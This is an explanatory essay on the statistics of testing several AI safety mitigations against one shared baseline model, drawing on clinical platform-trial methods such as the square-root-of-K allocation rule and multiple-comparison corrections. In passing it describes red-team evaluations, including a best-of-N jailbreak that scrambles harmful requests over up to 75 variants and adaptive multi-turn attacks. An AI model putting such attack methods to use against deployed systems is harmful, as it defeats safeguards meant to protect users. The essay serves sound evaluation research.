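# Comparing many AI safety mitigations against one shared baseline model: when sharing the control cuts the evaluation cost

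## What it means for many mitigations to share one baseline

AI developers test a safety measure, or mitigation, by comparing a model that has it with the same model without it. The mitigation may be an instruction in the prompt, a filter on the output, or fine-tuning, which changes the model itself through further training. The unmodified model is the baseline. A team testing several mitigations can gather new baseline results for each one or use a single set in every comparison. In medicine, platform trials often compare several treatments with one shared control group because that takes fewer patients. It is less clear how much of this saving carries over to AI, since test questions and model answers differ from patients in ways that affect the calculation.

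### Nine mitigations, 400 items

In a hypothetical example, a team has nine mitigations for one chat model and 400 test items, each a harmful request. An answer scores 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses, and the baseline model complies about half the time. The team can collect at most 7,200 model answers, enough for 18 passes through the items at one answer per item.

If every mitigation gets its own baseline run, the nine comparisons take 18 passes, nine for the mitigations and nine for the baseline, which uses the whole budget. If all nine share one baseline run, they take ten passes, or 4,000 answers. That leaves 3,200 answers, 44% of the budget, which the team can save or use to measure something better.

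Real evaluations look much like this. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) tests nine kinds of intervention on a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and reports each result as a difference from one unmodified baseline. Some interventions are safety instructions in the prompt, and others are small trained add-ons that alter the model's weights or internal activity. Two of the nine are comparisons rather than defences, trained on text with no ethical content. Six of the nine were each trained from three random seeds, so 21 rows of results use the same baseline figure for each attack. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), technical reports usually compare a base model with several fine-tuned versions of it or with a leaderboard of competitors. Tables of defences for AI agents often have the same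 layout, with an undefended row at the top, as in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The 400 items are also realistic. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) uses a benchmark of 400 fixed cases and measures a defence's effect as the defended score minus the undefended one.

### What a platform trial is

In a randomised trial, each patient gets a treatment chosen at random. The patients who get the same treatment form an arm, and the control arm gets a placebo or the existing treatment. A multi-arm trial has more than two arms, such as three drug arms and a control arm.

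A platform trial is a randomised trial that can add and drop arms while it runs, under rules set out in a master protocol. *Platform trials* (Mahar, Webb and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts with a control and one treatment. The investigators drop the treatment at the second interim analysis because it is not working, replace it with a new one, and later add another. When one of the new treatments proves better than the control, it becomes the control for the rest of the trial. By July 2022 there were 127 registered platform trials, with 823 arms in total. The best known may be RECOVERY, the University of Oxford's trial of COVID-19 treatments. *Randomization in the age of platform trials* (Kuznetsova, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomised almost 50,000 patients in four years and assessed 12 treatments.

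Kuznetsova and colleagues distinguish the operational efficiency of these trials, which comes from one network of hospitals following one protocol, from their statistical efficiency, which comes from the common control group. An AI team that runs all its mitigations through the same test software gets the operational efficiency with either shared or separate controls, so sharing the control affects only statistical efficiency. Nguyen, Hees and Hofner (2023), in *Platform Trials*, quantify this effect for a proposed trial of three treatments with 150 patients per arm. The trial needs 600 patients with a shared control, but 900 with a separate control for each treatment to have the same chance of detecting each drug's effect.

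Random assignment makes the arms of a trial alike on average, in both measured and unmeasured features, but only among patients who could have been assigned to either arm when they enrolled. Suppose a drug joins a platform trial in its third year. Control patients from the first year may have been sicker on entry, and ordinary care may have improved since, so comparing the drug's patients with them could make the drug look more effective than it is. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes concurrent controls, who were randomised while the drug was in the trial, from non-concurrent controls, who entered the control arm before the drug was added. The US drug regulator, the FDA, recommends in its draft guidance *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026) that the main comparison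 use only control patients who were eligible for the drug and could have received it at the time. The guidance adds that a shared control brings "considerable efficiency gains" even under that restriction.

### From patients to test items

Most of this vocabulary has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Platform trial | Evaluation of mitigations |
|---|---|
| Patient | Item: one test question, task or scenario |
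| Treatment | Mitigation |
| Control arm | Baseline model |
| Outcome | Scored answer |
| Recruiting patients | Computation, to produce and grade answers |
| Treatment joins or leaves | Team adds a mitigation or gives one up |
| Concurrent control | Baseline answers from the same period and conditions |

Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), in *PROMPT*, built a test protocol for medical prompts on this analogy. Each arm is a prompt. A prompt that lacks the component under test but keeps everything around it serves as the placebo, and a bare prompt serves as the baseline. They randomised the order of the calls, gave the model no memory between calls, and spread the testing over about two weeks so that a temporary state of the model service would not skew the results.

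They chose a single call, one prompt paired with one stimulus, as their experimental unit, whereas the table above would suggest the stimulus alone. This difference shows that the table's first row is imprecise. A patient in a trial is what the researchers sample, the source of an outcome, and the main unit of expense. These are separate in an evaluation, where the team samples items, observes answers, and pays for computation. Ten answers to one item are therefore ten observations but only one sampled item.

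The clearest difference from a medical trial is that every arm can answer every item, with no washout between them, whereas a patient normally gets one treatment. The nearest medical match is a patient who finishes one part of a platform trial, waits for the drug to wash out, and enrols in another part, which the FDA thinks may be reasonable in some trials. Lowet and Kurzeja replayed four fixed types of attack identically against every arm, so that no arm could do well by drawing easier requests. This replaces one function of randomisation in medicine, but it does not protect against changes in the service between runs. It also works less well for attacks that adapt. In their multi-turn tests, an attacking model based its messages on the target's replies, so two arms faced the same harmful goal but different conversations.

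The same model can also answer the same item repeatedly, so an evaluator can put one item to the baseline ten times, starting afresh each time, and see how much its answers vary by chance. A clinical trial usually cannot observe how much of one patient's outcome was luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and that doctors cannot undo a treatment to get a second independent result.

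A baseline result can be reused. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions using stored answers that the makers of the MMLU-Pro benchmark had already released. Similarly, the team with nine mitigations could use last month's baseline results instead of running the baseline again. For any mitigation developed since then, those results would be what trial researchers call a non-concurrent control, and they would raise the same suspicion as in a trial if the test software or the way the model is served has changed in the meantime.

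### Variance, standard error and power

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) suggests thinking of the items in an evaluation as a draw from a much larger universe of possible questions. An arm's score on 400 items is then an estimate of its average over that universe, which is what the team wants to know.

Variance measures how spread out the scores are: it is the average squared distance from their mean. If half the scores are 1 and half are 0, the mean is 0.5, every score lies 0.5 away from it, and the variance is 0.25. The standard error is the typical distance between the sample's average and the average that the team is after. To get it, divide the variance by the number of scores and take the square root:

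√(0.25 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

The standard error grows when a test has fewer questions. In Wang's example, a model answers half of the 164 questions on a programming test correctly, and the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

The measured difference between a mitigation and the baseline includes the noise in both measurements. When the two averages are independent, their variances add, so the difference has a standard error of about √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5 points. At the usual 5% false-positive rate, the team needs to see a difference of about 7 points before it concludes that the mitigation has an effect. Half of the variance behind that threshold comes from the baseline, so measuring the baseline more precisely would lower the threshold.

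Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real effect. With the 7-point threshold, the team would detect a true drop in compliance from 50% to 40% about four times in five, but a true drop from 50% to 45% less than one time in three.

All these figures assume independent draws, meaning that knowing one score doesn't help predict another once the overall average is known. Test items often violate this assumption. Suppose the 400 requests were 40 scenarios, each in ten wordings, and the model always treated the ten wordings alike. The team would then effectively have 40 draws, and the standard error would be 7.9 points instead of 2.5. Real items are seldom so repetitive, but Anthropic found that on popular evaluations, a standard error that accounts for such clusters can be more than three times as large as one that ignores them. The two arms are also not independent of each other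 if they answer the same items. Lowet and Kurzeja assumed they were for most of their margins of error, adding the two arms' variances as in the calculation above. This common simplification will often make the margins wider than necessary when the arms share items.

### What the money goes on

Sharing a baseline saves model answers, and the number of answers a run takes depends heavily on the test. A fixed attack needs one answer per goal. In the best-of-N attack that Lowet and Kurzeja used, the attacker scrambles a request at random and tries up to 75 variants. Over 100 goals, that is up to 7,500 answers per arm, more than the whole budget in the invented case. Prices vary as much. Hu and colleagues estimate that a minimal run of their protocol takes about 150 calls and costs about 15 dollars. At ten cents a call, the 3,200 answers that the team saves are worth 320 dollars, which would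 hardly justify any loss of reliability. The saving could be large if each item were a long agent task.

Sharing a baseline does not reduce the work of preparing test items. Somebody still has to write or find them, check them, and keep them out of the training data. Lowet and Kurzeja had 259 harmful goals in their held-out pool. The team in the example needs its 400 items whether the baseline answers them once or nine times. The medical comparison can mislead here, because a trial that shares its control does need fewer patients.

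The choice of control group doesn't affect the cost of making the mitigations. A prompt instruction costs almost nothing to write, but for their trained add-ons, Lowet and Kurzeja generated about 18,000 synthetic documents, some 45 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and then did the same again for the comparison text. For a team testing fine-tunes of this kind, the baseline answers may be a small part of the total cost, whereas a team testing nine prompts spends nearly everything on evaluation.

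### Three views of the shared baseline

The team needs to know when comparing many mitigations against one shared baseline takes fewer answers than using separate baselines and gives equally trustworthy verdicts. There are three competing views on this.

- Share the control: one baseline can serve every comparison, and the team should spend some of the answers it frees on measuring that baseline more precisely, in a proportion that trial statisticians take from a square-root rule.
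- Beware of the errors it spreads: if the baseline happens to comply unusually often in the one run that everybody uses, all nine mitigations look better than they are, a danger that the FDA describes as "multiple correlated erroneous findings".
- Look to the shared test items for precision: a paired comparison, which takes the difference between two arms on each item, removes much of the noise that a larger control group would otherwise have to average out.

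## The case for one shared control group

Trial statisticians favour a shared control because investigators don't have to recruit a new placebo group for every drug. Mielke (2023), in *Adaptive Platform Trials*, gives the example of a rare disease for which doctors can recruit 100 patients a year to test three drugs. Three separate trials would divide those patients into six groups of about 16, while one trial with a shared control would divide them into four groups of 25. The shared control therefore lets doctors test each drug on a larger group, and compare it with a larger control, using the same 100 patients.

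The investigators can improve the design further by making the control group larger than each mitigation group, since every comparison uses its results. A short calculation gives the best size.

### Why the control should be √K times as large

Suppose K treatments share one control. Each treatment has nₜ patients, the control has n₀, and the outcomes of individual patients have variance σ². The average over n patients then has variance σ²/n. The variances of independent averages add, so one comparison of a treatment with the control has variance

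σ²(1/nₜ + 1/n₀).

Take separate trials first. With N patients in all, each of the K trials gets N/K of them and does best to split them evenly, which puts N/(2K) in each arm. The variance of each comparison is

σ²(2K/N + 2K/N) = 4Kσ²/N.

With a shared control, the same N patients have to cover K treatment groups and one control group, so Knₜ + n₀ = N. Let r be the allocation ratio, n₀/nₜ. Then nₜ = N/(K + r) and n₀ = rN/(K + r), and the variance of each comparison becomes

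(σ²/N)(K + r)(1 + 1/r) = (σ²/N)(K + 1 + r + K/r).

The ratio affects only the last two terms. Raising r increases the term r, because a bigger control leaves fewer patients for the treatments. It also shrinks K/r, because the control's average becomes less noisy. To find the best compromise, rewrite the sum:

r + K/r = 2√K + (√r − √(K/r))².

The square cannot be negative, and it is zero only when r = √K. The variance is therefore smallest when the control has √K times as many patients as each treatment. At that ratio, K + 1 + 2√K equals (1 + √K)², and each comparison has variance

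σ²(1 + √K)²/N.

Dividing this variance by 4Kσ²/N compares the shared design with separate trials that use the same total number of patients. The table also gives the result for equal groups (r = 1), where the variance is 2(K + 1)σ²/N.

| Treatments (K) | Control size relative to each treatment (√K) | Control's share of all patients | Variance relative to separate trials, equal groups | Variance relative to separate trials, √K ratio |
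|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 41% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 2 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 3 | 25% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 4 | 20% | 0.53 | 0.39 |

These ratios also give the reduction in patients needed for the same precision. Nguyen and colleagues describe a three-treatment trial with equal groups that needs 600 patients instead of 900. If the control group were √3 times as large as each treatment group, the trial would need about 560.

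The ratio in the last column never falls below one quarter, however many treatments there are. Separate trials use half their patients as controls, whereas a shared control takes only a small share of the sample when there are many treatments. Each treatment group can then be nearly twice as large, which nearly halves its part of the variance. The control's part, which is half the total in a separate trial, almost disappears because the control group is much larger than any treatment group. The remaining variance is therefore just over a quarter of the variance in separate trials. With equal groups, the control estimate is as noisy as each treatment estimate, so the ratio never falls below one half.

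For a fixed N, the variance of every comparison still grows with K, but more slowly than in separate trials. Mielke works out an example with four drugs. Four separate trials of 200 patients use 800 patients, 400 of them as controls, and each trial has a 90.2% chance of detecting its drug's effect. With a shared control group twice the size of each drug group, 450 patients give the same power, and only 150 of them are controls. With this design, 800 patients would be enough for nine drugs, which would take 1,800 in separate trials. Mielke adds that investigators rarely have nine drugs ready at the same time.

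### The rule applied to nine mitigations

Under the √K rule, the team with nine mitigations and 7,200 model answers would allocate 1,800 answers to the baseline and 600 to each mitigation. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of each comparison would fall from 3.5 percentage points to 2.4, and the smallest difference the team could call an effect would fall from about 7 points to 4.6. The team would then detect a true drop in compliance from 50% to 45% more than half the time, instead of less than a third.

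The team could also keep the original precision and collect fewer answers. Sharing the baseline with equal arms cuts the total to 4,000, and using the √K ratio cuts it further to 3,200. Sharing alone therefore gives four fifths of the full saving.

The √K ratio does not have to be exact. With nine mitigations, the variance is 3% above the minimum if the baseline is twice as large as each mitigation arm, and less than 2% above it if the baseline is four times as large. With few treatments, even equal groups lose little power. Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials*, simulated a cholesterol trial with two treatments and 92 patients. Each comparison had 80.5% power with the √K ratio and 79.8% with equal groups.

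### Dunnett's result

Bofill Roig and colleagues credit the rule to Dunnett (1955), in *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*. Dunnett, who worked for the American Cyanamid Company, was writing for people such as agronomists, who leave a few plots untreated, and pharmacologists, who test drug samples against a standard preparation. But Dunnett himself wrote that "several authors" had already pointed out that the variance is smallest at √K, and cited a 1952 textbook by Finney on biological assay.

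Dunnett's contribution was about confidence in all the comparisons together. An experimenter who tests nine treatments may want 95% confidence that all nine intervals contain the true differences, which is stricter than 95% for each. A larger control group makes each comparison more precise, but it also weakens the correlation between the comparisons' errors (discussed in the next section), which slightly lowers the chance that all nine intervals are right at once. The best ratio for joint confidence could therefore be lower than √K.

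Dunnett computed how far the best ratio falls below √K for two, four and nine treatments. At about 95% joint confidence, it was only slightly below √K unless the experiment had very few observations. In further calculations at 99%, it was even closer to √K. At 75% it was well below √K, and a control √K times as large as each treatment group gave lower joint confidence than equal groups did. Dunnett concluded that experimenters who want joint confidence of about 95% or more should use roughly √K. A team that is only screening mitigations and will accept a fair number of wrong verdicts has less reason to enlarge the baseline group.

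### What large trials did

The two best-known platform trials in Britain both put twice as many patients in the control group as in each treatment group. In April 2020, RECOVERY (2020) was testing four drugs against usual care in patients hospitalised with COVID-19. Its protocol set the ratio at 2:1:1:1:1, where the control's two is the square root of the number of drugs. When a hospital lacked a drug or a patient could not safely take one, the computer chose among the remaining arms but kept the control at two, although the square root for three, two or one drugs would be 1.73, 1.41 or 1. By the variance formula, for the same total number of patients, this simplification raises the variance of each comparison by almost nothing with three drugs, 3% with two and 12.5% with one.

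*Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* (Sirkis, Jones and Bowden, 2022) lists the trial's patient numbers up to June 2020: 4,321 on usual care, 2,104 on the steroid dexamethasone, 1,616 on the antiviral combination lopinavir-ritonavir and 1,561 on hydroxychloroquine. Separate control groups, each as large as its drug group, would have needed 5,281 patients for these three drugs alone. That is 960 more than the trial used, and each comparison would have been less precise. The investigators compared each drug only with control patients who could have received it, so not all 4,321 counted in every comparison.

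STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial, began with five treatments, and the square root of five is 2.24. In *Issues in applying multi-arm multi-stage methodology to a clinical trial*, Sydes, Parmar and colleagues (2009) explain that they assigned two patients to the control for each patient on a given treatment because all five comparisons depend on the control group. They report that, with the trial's other settings, this ratio maximizes each comparison's power for a fixed number of patients. Using 2 instead of 2.24 raises the variance by about 0.3%.

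Not all designs enlarge the control group. In *Decision rules for identifying combination therapies in open-entry, randomized controlled platform trials*, Meyer, Mesenbrink and colleagues (2021) simulated a platform in which every new group of arms brings its own standard-care patients. The share of each group assigned to standard care falls as more groups run at once, which keeps the pooled controls equal in number to the patients on each new combination. In most of the earlier simulations they review, platform trials needed fewer patients or less time than a series of two-arm trials. These savings are limited evidence for sharing a control, because many of the platforms also stopped failing treatments early or assigned more patients to promising ones, and the simulations do not separate the effects of these features from the effect of sharing.

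### Treatments that join late

The calculation so far assumes that every treatment can use the whole control group, which is seldom true for long in a platform trial. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* (Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues, 2020) describes how this changed in STAMPEDE. The investigators stopped recruiting early to two of the original five treatments for lack of activity, and they have added five new ones since November 2011. They compare each new treatment only with control patients recruited over the same period.

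Bofill Roig and colleagues worked out the best allocation for the simplest trial of this kind, which has a fixed number of patients, one control and two treatments, A and B, with B entering while the trial is under way. They estimate each effect separately within each period and then combine the estimates, which protects the result against changes over time. They minimize the larger of the two variances so that both treatments have the same chance of being shown to work.

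If the investigators can choose when B enters, they should start it with A, and the √K rule holds. If B enters later, the rule no longer holds in general. Suppose the trial has already used more than half its patients when B enters. Even if all the remaining patients go to B and the control, B's comparison will have fewer patients than A's already has. Adding patients to A would improve the more precise comparison and leave fewer patients for B's. It is therefore best to stop recruiting for A and split the remaining patients equally between B and the control. This amounts to running two separate trials, one after the other, so sharing the control saves nothing.

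That conclusion depends on the aim as well as the timing. Other statisticians have minimised the sum of the two variances instead. By that criterion, a few more patients for A just after the halfway point would reduce A's variance about four times as much as they would increase B's, because B's comparison requires new control patients anyway and A's can use them too. Sharing would remain beneficial until B entered about two thirds of the way through. A team that wants low average variance across its mitigations can therefore benefit from a late overlap that would not help a team whose priority is its least precise comparison.

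When B enters earlier, the two treatments should overlap, but with unequal numbers of patients. In the simulated cholesterol trial, B joined after a quarter of the patients. The √K ratio gave A's comparison 85% power and B's only 68%. The best allocation moved patients from A to B, which gave the two comparisons 77% and 76% power. In another version, B joined after a third of the patients and A finished before the end. During the overlap, the √K rule would assign 12 patients to each treatment and 17 to the control. The best allocation keeps 17 in the control but assigns 8 to A and 16 to B. The √K ratio is right for the overlap only in special cases, such as when A runs alone for as long as B does. Bofill Roig and colleagues leave trials with more than two treatments as an open problem.

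Sharing a control still reduces the number of patients needed when the treatments are tested over periods that only partly overlap. Mielke gives figures for a planned trial whose outcome is survival. Separate studies would need 1,071 patients per comparison. Two drugs sharing a control would need 716 per comparison if they start together and 927 if one starts a year after the other. Five drugs entering a year apart would need 807. The drop to 716 is larger than the formula allows, probably because two drugs competing for the same patients take longer to recruit, so the trial follows each patient for longer and records more deaths.

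The ratio also has to change as treatments enter and leave the trial. Mielke shows it falling from 1.73 to 1.41 to 1 as a trial shrinks from three drugs to one. *An Optimal Two-Period Multiarm Platform Design with New Experimental Arms* (Pan, Yuan and Ye, 2022) covers the addition of drugs, using a study of childhood bone cancer that starts with two and later adds two more. The design starts with a control group √2 times as large as each drug group, uses a new ratio while all four drugs are open, and returns to √2 once the original two have finished. It increases the total number of patients so that the new drugs do not weaken the comparisons already under way.

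An AI team can often avoid the problem because models, unlike patients, can be held until all of them are ready to test. If all nine mitigations will be ready by the end of the month, the team can test them together and use the plain √K rule. If one arrives later, the team can either rerun the baseline and lose part of the saving, or use non-concurrent controls.

### Assumptions behind the rule

The √K rule is exact only under certain conditions, which a randomised trial meets fairly well and an AI evaluation may not.

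The derivation covers only comparisons with the control. A team may also want to know which of two mitigations is better, and extra baseline answers don't help with that. With nine mitigations and a fixed total number of answers, the variance of a comparison between two mitigations is 20% larger under the √K ratio than with equal arms. It is still a third smaller than with nine separate baselines, which leave fewer answers for the mitigations.

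The √K ratio also requires every arm to have the same variance. If the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is σ₀ in the control and σₜ in each treatment, the best ratio is √K × σ₀/σₜ. The difference hardly mattered in RECOVERY, where about 26% of patients died on usual care and 23% on dexamethasone. Sirkis and colleagues put the best split for those two arms at 51% to 49%. A mitigation can change the outcome far more. If it cuts compliance from 50% to 5%, the variance of an answer's score falls from 0.25 to about 0.05, because nearly all the answers are now refusals. If all nine mitigations worked that well, the baseline should get about seven times as many answers as each mitigation, instead of three times. The team doesn't know the variances in advance, but a small pilot run would give a rough estimate.

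Cost matters in the same way. The rule treats a control patient as exactly as expensive as a treated one. If an observation costs c₀ in the control and cₜ in a treatment arm, and the total budget is fixed, the ratio becomes

n₀/nₜ = √K × (σ₀/σₜ) × √(cₜ/c₀).

A mitigation that runs a second model as a filter may cost more per answer than the bare baseline. If it costs four times as much, the best ratio of baseline answers to answers per mitigation doubles from three to six, for nine mitigations with equal variances. An attacker that stops at its first success also raises the best ratio, because it needs fewer tries against an undefended model than against a well-defended one. Stored baseline answers cost nothing to reuse, so the team should use all that are still comparable.

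The formula assumes that every observation is an independent draw, and test items meet this condition less well than any of the others. Each new patient in a clinical trial is roughly an independent draw, but in the example all ten arms answer the same 400 items, and a baseline with 1,800 answers has to answer each item four or five times.

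## The case for caution about a shared control

The √K rule concerns the precision of a single comparison. A team testing nine mitigations compares them all with the same baseline figure, so a chance error in that figure affects all nine verdicts. This happens even if every answer is an independent draw, as the calculations below assume.

Suppose each of the ten arms gives 400 answers and none of the nine mitigations has any effect, so the true compliance rate is 50% in every arm. The baseline's standard error is 2.5 points, so about one baseline run in 44 will be measured at 55% or higher. If the baseline is measured at exactly 55%, a useless mitigation will appear to cut compliance by 5 points on average. A mitigation counts as effective if it appears to cut compliance by about 7 points or more. Each of the nine has a 22% chance of reaching that by luck, so on average two will. If the baseline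 had been measured at its true 50%, each would have had only a 0.3% chance.

Measuring the baseline too low can hide real effects. If the true compliance rate is 50% but the baseline comes out at 45%, a mitigation that cuts compliance to 40% has about one chance in five of passing, instead of four in five. Errors in a shared control also affect clinical trials, where every drug looks better than it is if the control patients happen to do badly.

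### The correlation between two comparisons

Let T₁ and T₂ be the measured averages of two mitigations, and B the measured average of the baseline. The two comparisons are T₁ − B and T₂ − B. The only source of error they have in common is B, so their covariance (the average product of their errors) is the variance of B, which is σ²/n₀. Dividing the covariance by the variance of one comparison, σ²(1/nₜ + 1/n₀), gives the correlation:

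(1/n₀) / (1/nₜ + 1/n₀) = nₜ/(nₜ + n₀) = 1/(1 + r),

where r is again the allocation ratio. With equal arms the correlation is 0.5. It falls to 0.33 when the control is twice as large as each treatment arm, as in RECOVERY, and to 0.25 at the √K ratio for nine mitigations. With own controls it is zero.

Nguyen and colleagues extend the formula to treatments that join late and share only some of their controls. If two treatments each have 150 patients and 150 concurrent controls, but share only 70 of those controls, the correlation is 0.5 × 70/150, or 0.23.

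### Fewer trials with an error, more errors per trial

Three companies proposed the three-treatment trial that Nguyen and colleagues studied, in which each would test a drug against one common control. They asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, for advice, arguing that they were sharing a protocol only for convenience and that the agency should treat the results as three stand-alone trials. The EMA replied that the shared control made the three decisions dependent on one another, and asked the companies to limit the risk of a false positive across the whole trial.

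Nguyen and colleagues simulated the trial with 150 patients per arm and three drugs that did nothing, testing each drug at the usual 5% level. Sharing the control lowered the chance of at least one false positive, known as the family-wise error rate, from 0.140 to 0.125. But it raised the chance of two or more false positives from 0.007 to 0.021, and the chance of three from about 0.0001 to 0.003.

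Both designs averaged about 0.15 false positives per trial, because three tests at 5% each produce that average whether or not they are correlated. With a shared control, more trials have no false positives, but those with at least one are more likely to have several.

The same pattern is stronger with more arms. For nine useless mitigations, the probabilities are:

| Design | At least one false positive | Two or more | Three or more |
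|---|---|---|---|
| Own baselines | 37% | 7% | 0.8% |
| Shared baseline, equal arms | 27% | 10% | 4% |
| Shared baseline, three times as large | 34% | 8% | 2% |

A large control increases power and, as the last row illustrates, makes it less likely that several errors occur at once. The FDA mentions both benefits.

The harm from clustered false positives depends on how the team uses the results. If it ships only one mitigation, three false positives hurt it about as much as one. A shared baseline is riskier for a team that deploys every mitigation that passes and expects each to catch what the others miss, because one bad baseline run could leave it with three mitigations that do nothing.

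A shared control also makes detections of real effects cluster. When Nguyen and colleagues assumed every drug was effective and fixed the total at 600 patients, sharing the control raised the chance of detecting all the drugs but lowered the chance of detecting at least one. That lower chance is a disadvantage for a team that needs only one working mitigation.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Dunnett

Statisticians can bring the family-wise error rate back to 5% by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison. Suppose the five best of the nine mitigations cut measured compliance by 13, 12, 11, 9.6 and 8 points, and the other four by less than 5. With 400 answers per arm, the uncorrected threshold is 6.9 points, so all five pass.

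Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the mitigation does nothing) now has to be below 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. That raises the threshold to 9.8 points, and only the first three mitigations pass. The correction works however the comparisons are correlated, because the chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the nine separate chances, which is at most 5%.

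Holm's correction starts the same way but loosens the threshold at each step. The team sorts the p-values and tests the smallest against 0.05/9, the next against 0.05/8, then 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The divisor can shrink because each mitigation that has passed leaves one fewer that could still produce a first false positive. The 9.6-point drop ranks fourth and passes, because its p-value of 0.0066 is below the limit of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The 8-point drop fails, with a p-value of 0.024 against a limit of 0.01.

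Dunnett's correction, the main subject of the 1955 paper, accounts for the correlation between the comparisons. Errors from a shared control tend to occur together, so nine comparisons are less likely to produce at least one false positive than nine independent ones, and a threshold of 9.5 points is enough. The same four mitigations pass as under Holm. The advantage over Bonferroni is small here, and it shrinks further with a larger control because the comparisons are then less correlated.

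In the simulated trial of three useless drugs, Bonferroni's correction cut the family-wise error rate to 0.044 and Dunnett's cut it to 0.049. Both also reduced the chance of two or more false positives to about 0.005, compared with 0.007 when each drug had its own control and no correction was applied.

The number of comparisons grows quickly if the team also wants to rank its mitigations. Ranking nine models takes 36 comparisons, while comparing each with a shared baseline takes nine. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's correction to the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after correction, although each would have been significant on its own by an ordinary two-sample calculation. Chandrahas had only total scores and could not match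 the models' answers question by question, which would probably have made the test more sensitive.

### When the correction uses up the saving

A stricter threshold reduces power, and with enough treatments the loss can exceed the gain from sharing. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the total at 600 patients, made one drug effective and the rest ineffective, and increased the number of drugs from two to ten. Without correction, the shared control was always better. With Bonferroni's correction, it had no more power than uncorrected separate controls once there were five or more drugs. With Dunnett's correction, this happened at six or more. Using the √K ratio instead of equal arms raised that point to about eight drugs.

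These crossovers occur partly because the total number of patients is fixed. With five drugs and 600 patients, giving each drug its own control leaves 60 patients per group, and both designs detect the effective drug only about 55% of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues instead increased the trial's size until it had 90% power, the corrected shared design needed fewer patients than separate controls at every number of drugs they tried. The difference does get small, though. For ten drugs with equal arms, the usual sample-size formula gives about 2,900 patients with separate controls, 2,550 with a shared control and Bonferroni's correction, and 1,600 with a shared control and no correction.

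The reason is that a correction raises the threshold by a set number of standard errors. That matters little for an effect many standard errors wide and a great deal for one near the limit of detection. The team with nine mitigations and 7,200 answers can see both cases, using the √K ratio for the shared baseline:

| Design | Smallest significant drop | Chance of detecting a 10-point drop | Chance of detecting a 5-point drop |
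|---|---|---|---|
| Own baselines, no correction | 6.9 points | 81% | 29% |
| Own baselines, Bonferroni | 9.8 points | 52% | 9% |
| Shared baseline, no correction | 4.6 points | 99% | 56% |
| Shared baseline, Bonferroni | 6.5 points | 93% | 26% |

For a 10-point drop, the corrected shared baseline still does much better than uncorrected separate baselines. For a 5-point drop, it does slightly worse. But if the team applies the same correction rule to both designs, sharing does better in every column. Correction therefore cancels the benefit of sharing only if the team corrects the shared design alone.

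### Whether a correction is due

There is a serious argument against ever correcting for multiple comparisons merely because they share a control. If three companies ran three separate trials, nobody would ask them to correct for one another's tests. A platform trial that gives each treatment its own control is statistically the same as those three trials, and sharing one control instead makes at least one false positive less likely. Nguyen and colleagues find it "counter-intuitive" to demand a correction for sharing alone.

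Having to correct for multiple testing can also discourage companies from sharing a control. In one analysis, a company with enough money for 300 patients may join a running platform with two other drugs. Once the platform has recruited more than 40 patients per arm, a company that has to make the correction would get more statistical power from running its own trial.

The FDA largely accepts this argument. Its 2026 draft guidance generally advises against correcting for multiple comparisons across different drugs in one trial, because they answer separate clinical questions and the expected number of false positives is the same as in separate trials. It makes an exception for closely related treatments, such as several doses or formulations of one drug. The FDA also wants sponsors and reviewers to consider the higher chance of several errors at once when they assess a design and judge how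 persuasive the results are.

European policy is less settled. The EMA's 2017 guideline on multiple testing requires control of the family-wise error rate in confirmatory trials, but its drafters did not have platform trials in mind. In a presentation, Hofner and Pétavy (2018) preferred a separate control arm for each drug's part of a trial. Pétavy was then the EMA's head of biostatistics. In its *Concept paper on platform trials* (2022), the EMA announced a fuller paper that would cover false positives, with a draft due in March 2024, but later said that this might take longer. Slides from a 2025 meeting of EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, list both that paper and a revision of the 2017 guideline as planned work.

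The FDA's distinction applies fairly well to AI. An institute that tests safety filters from nine companies, each of which will decide separately whether to sell its product, is answering nine separate questions and has little reason to correct for multiple comparisons. Testing nine wordings of one safety prompt is more like testing nine doses of one drug. The team wants to know whether any of the wordings works, and any of the nine tests could produce a false positive. Most internal comparisons of mitigations are probably closer to the second case.

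Even then, the team has to decide which comparisons to correct for. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer platform, has tested more than 20 treatments over more than ten years, with at most about five running at once. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it would make a large difference whether the correction covered five treatments or 20, and that nobody knows the final number in advance. A team that keeps testing new prompts against the same stored baseline has the same problem.

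### Picking the best of nine

Teams often skip the tests and take whichever mitigation scored best. The winner's measured effect is then too large on average, because the top score usually comes partly from luck.

When all nine mitigations are equally good, the winner's score is the highest of nine independent draws from the same normal distribution, which on average lies about 1.5 standard errors above the mean. With 400 answers per arm, each mitigation's own standard error is 2.5 points, so the winner looks about 3.7 points better than it is. If one mitigation is far better than the rest, it will win regardless of luck, and its score will be barely exaggerated.

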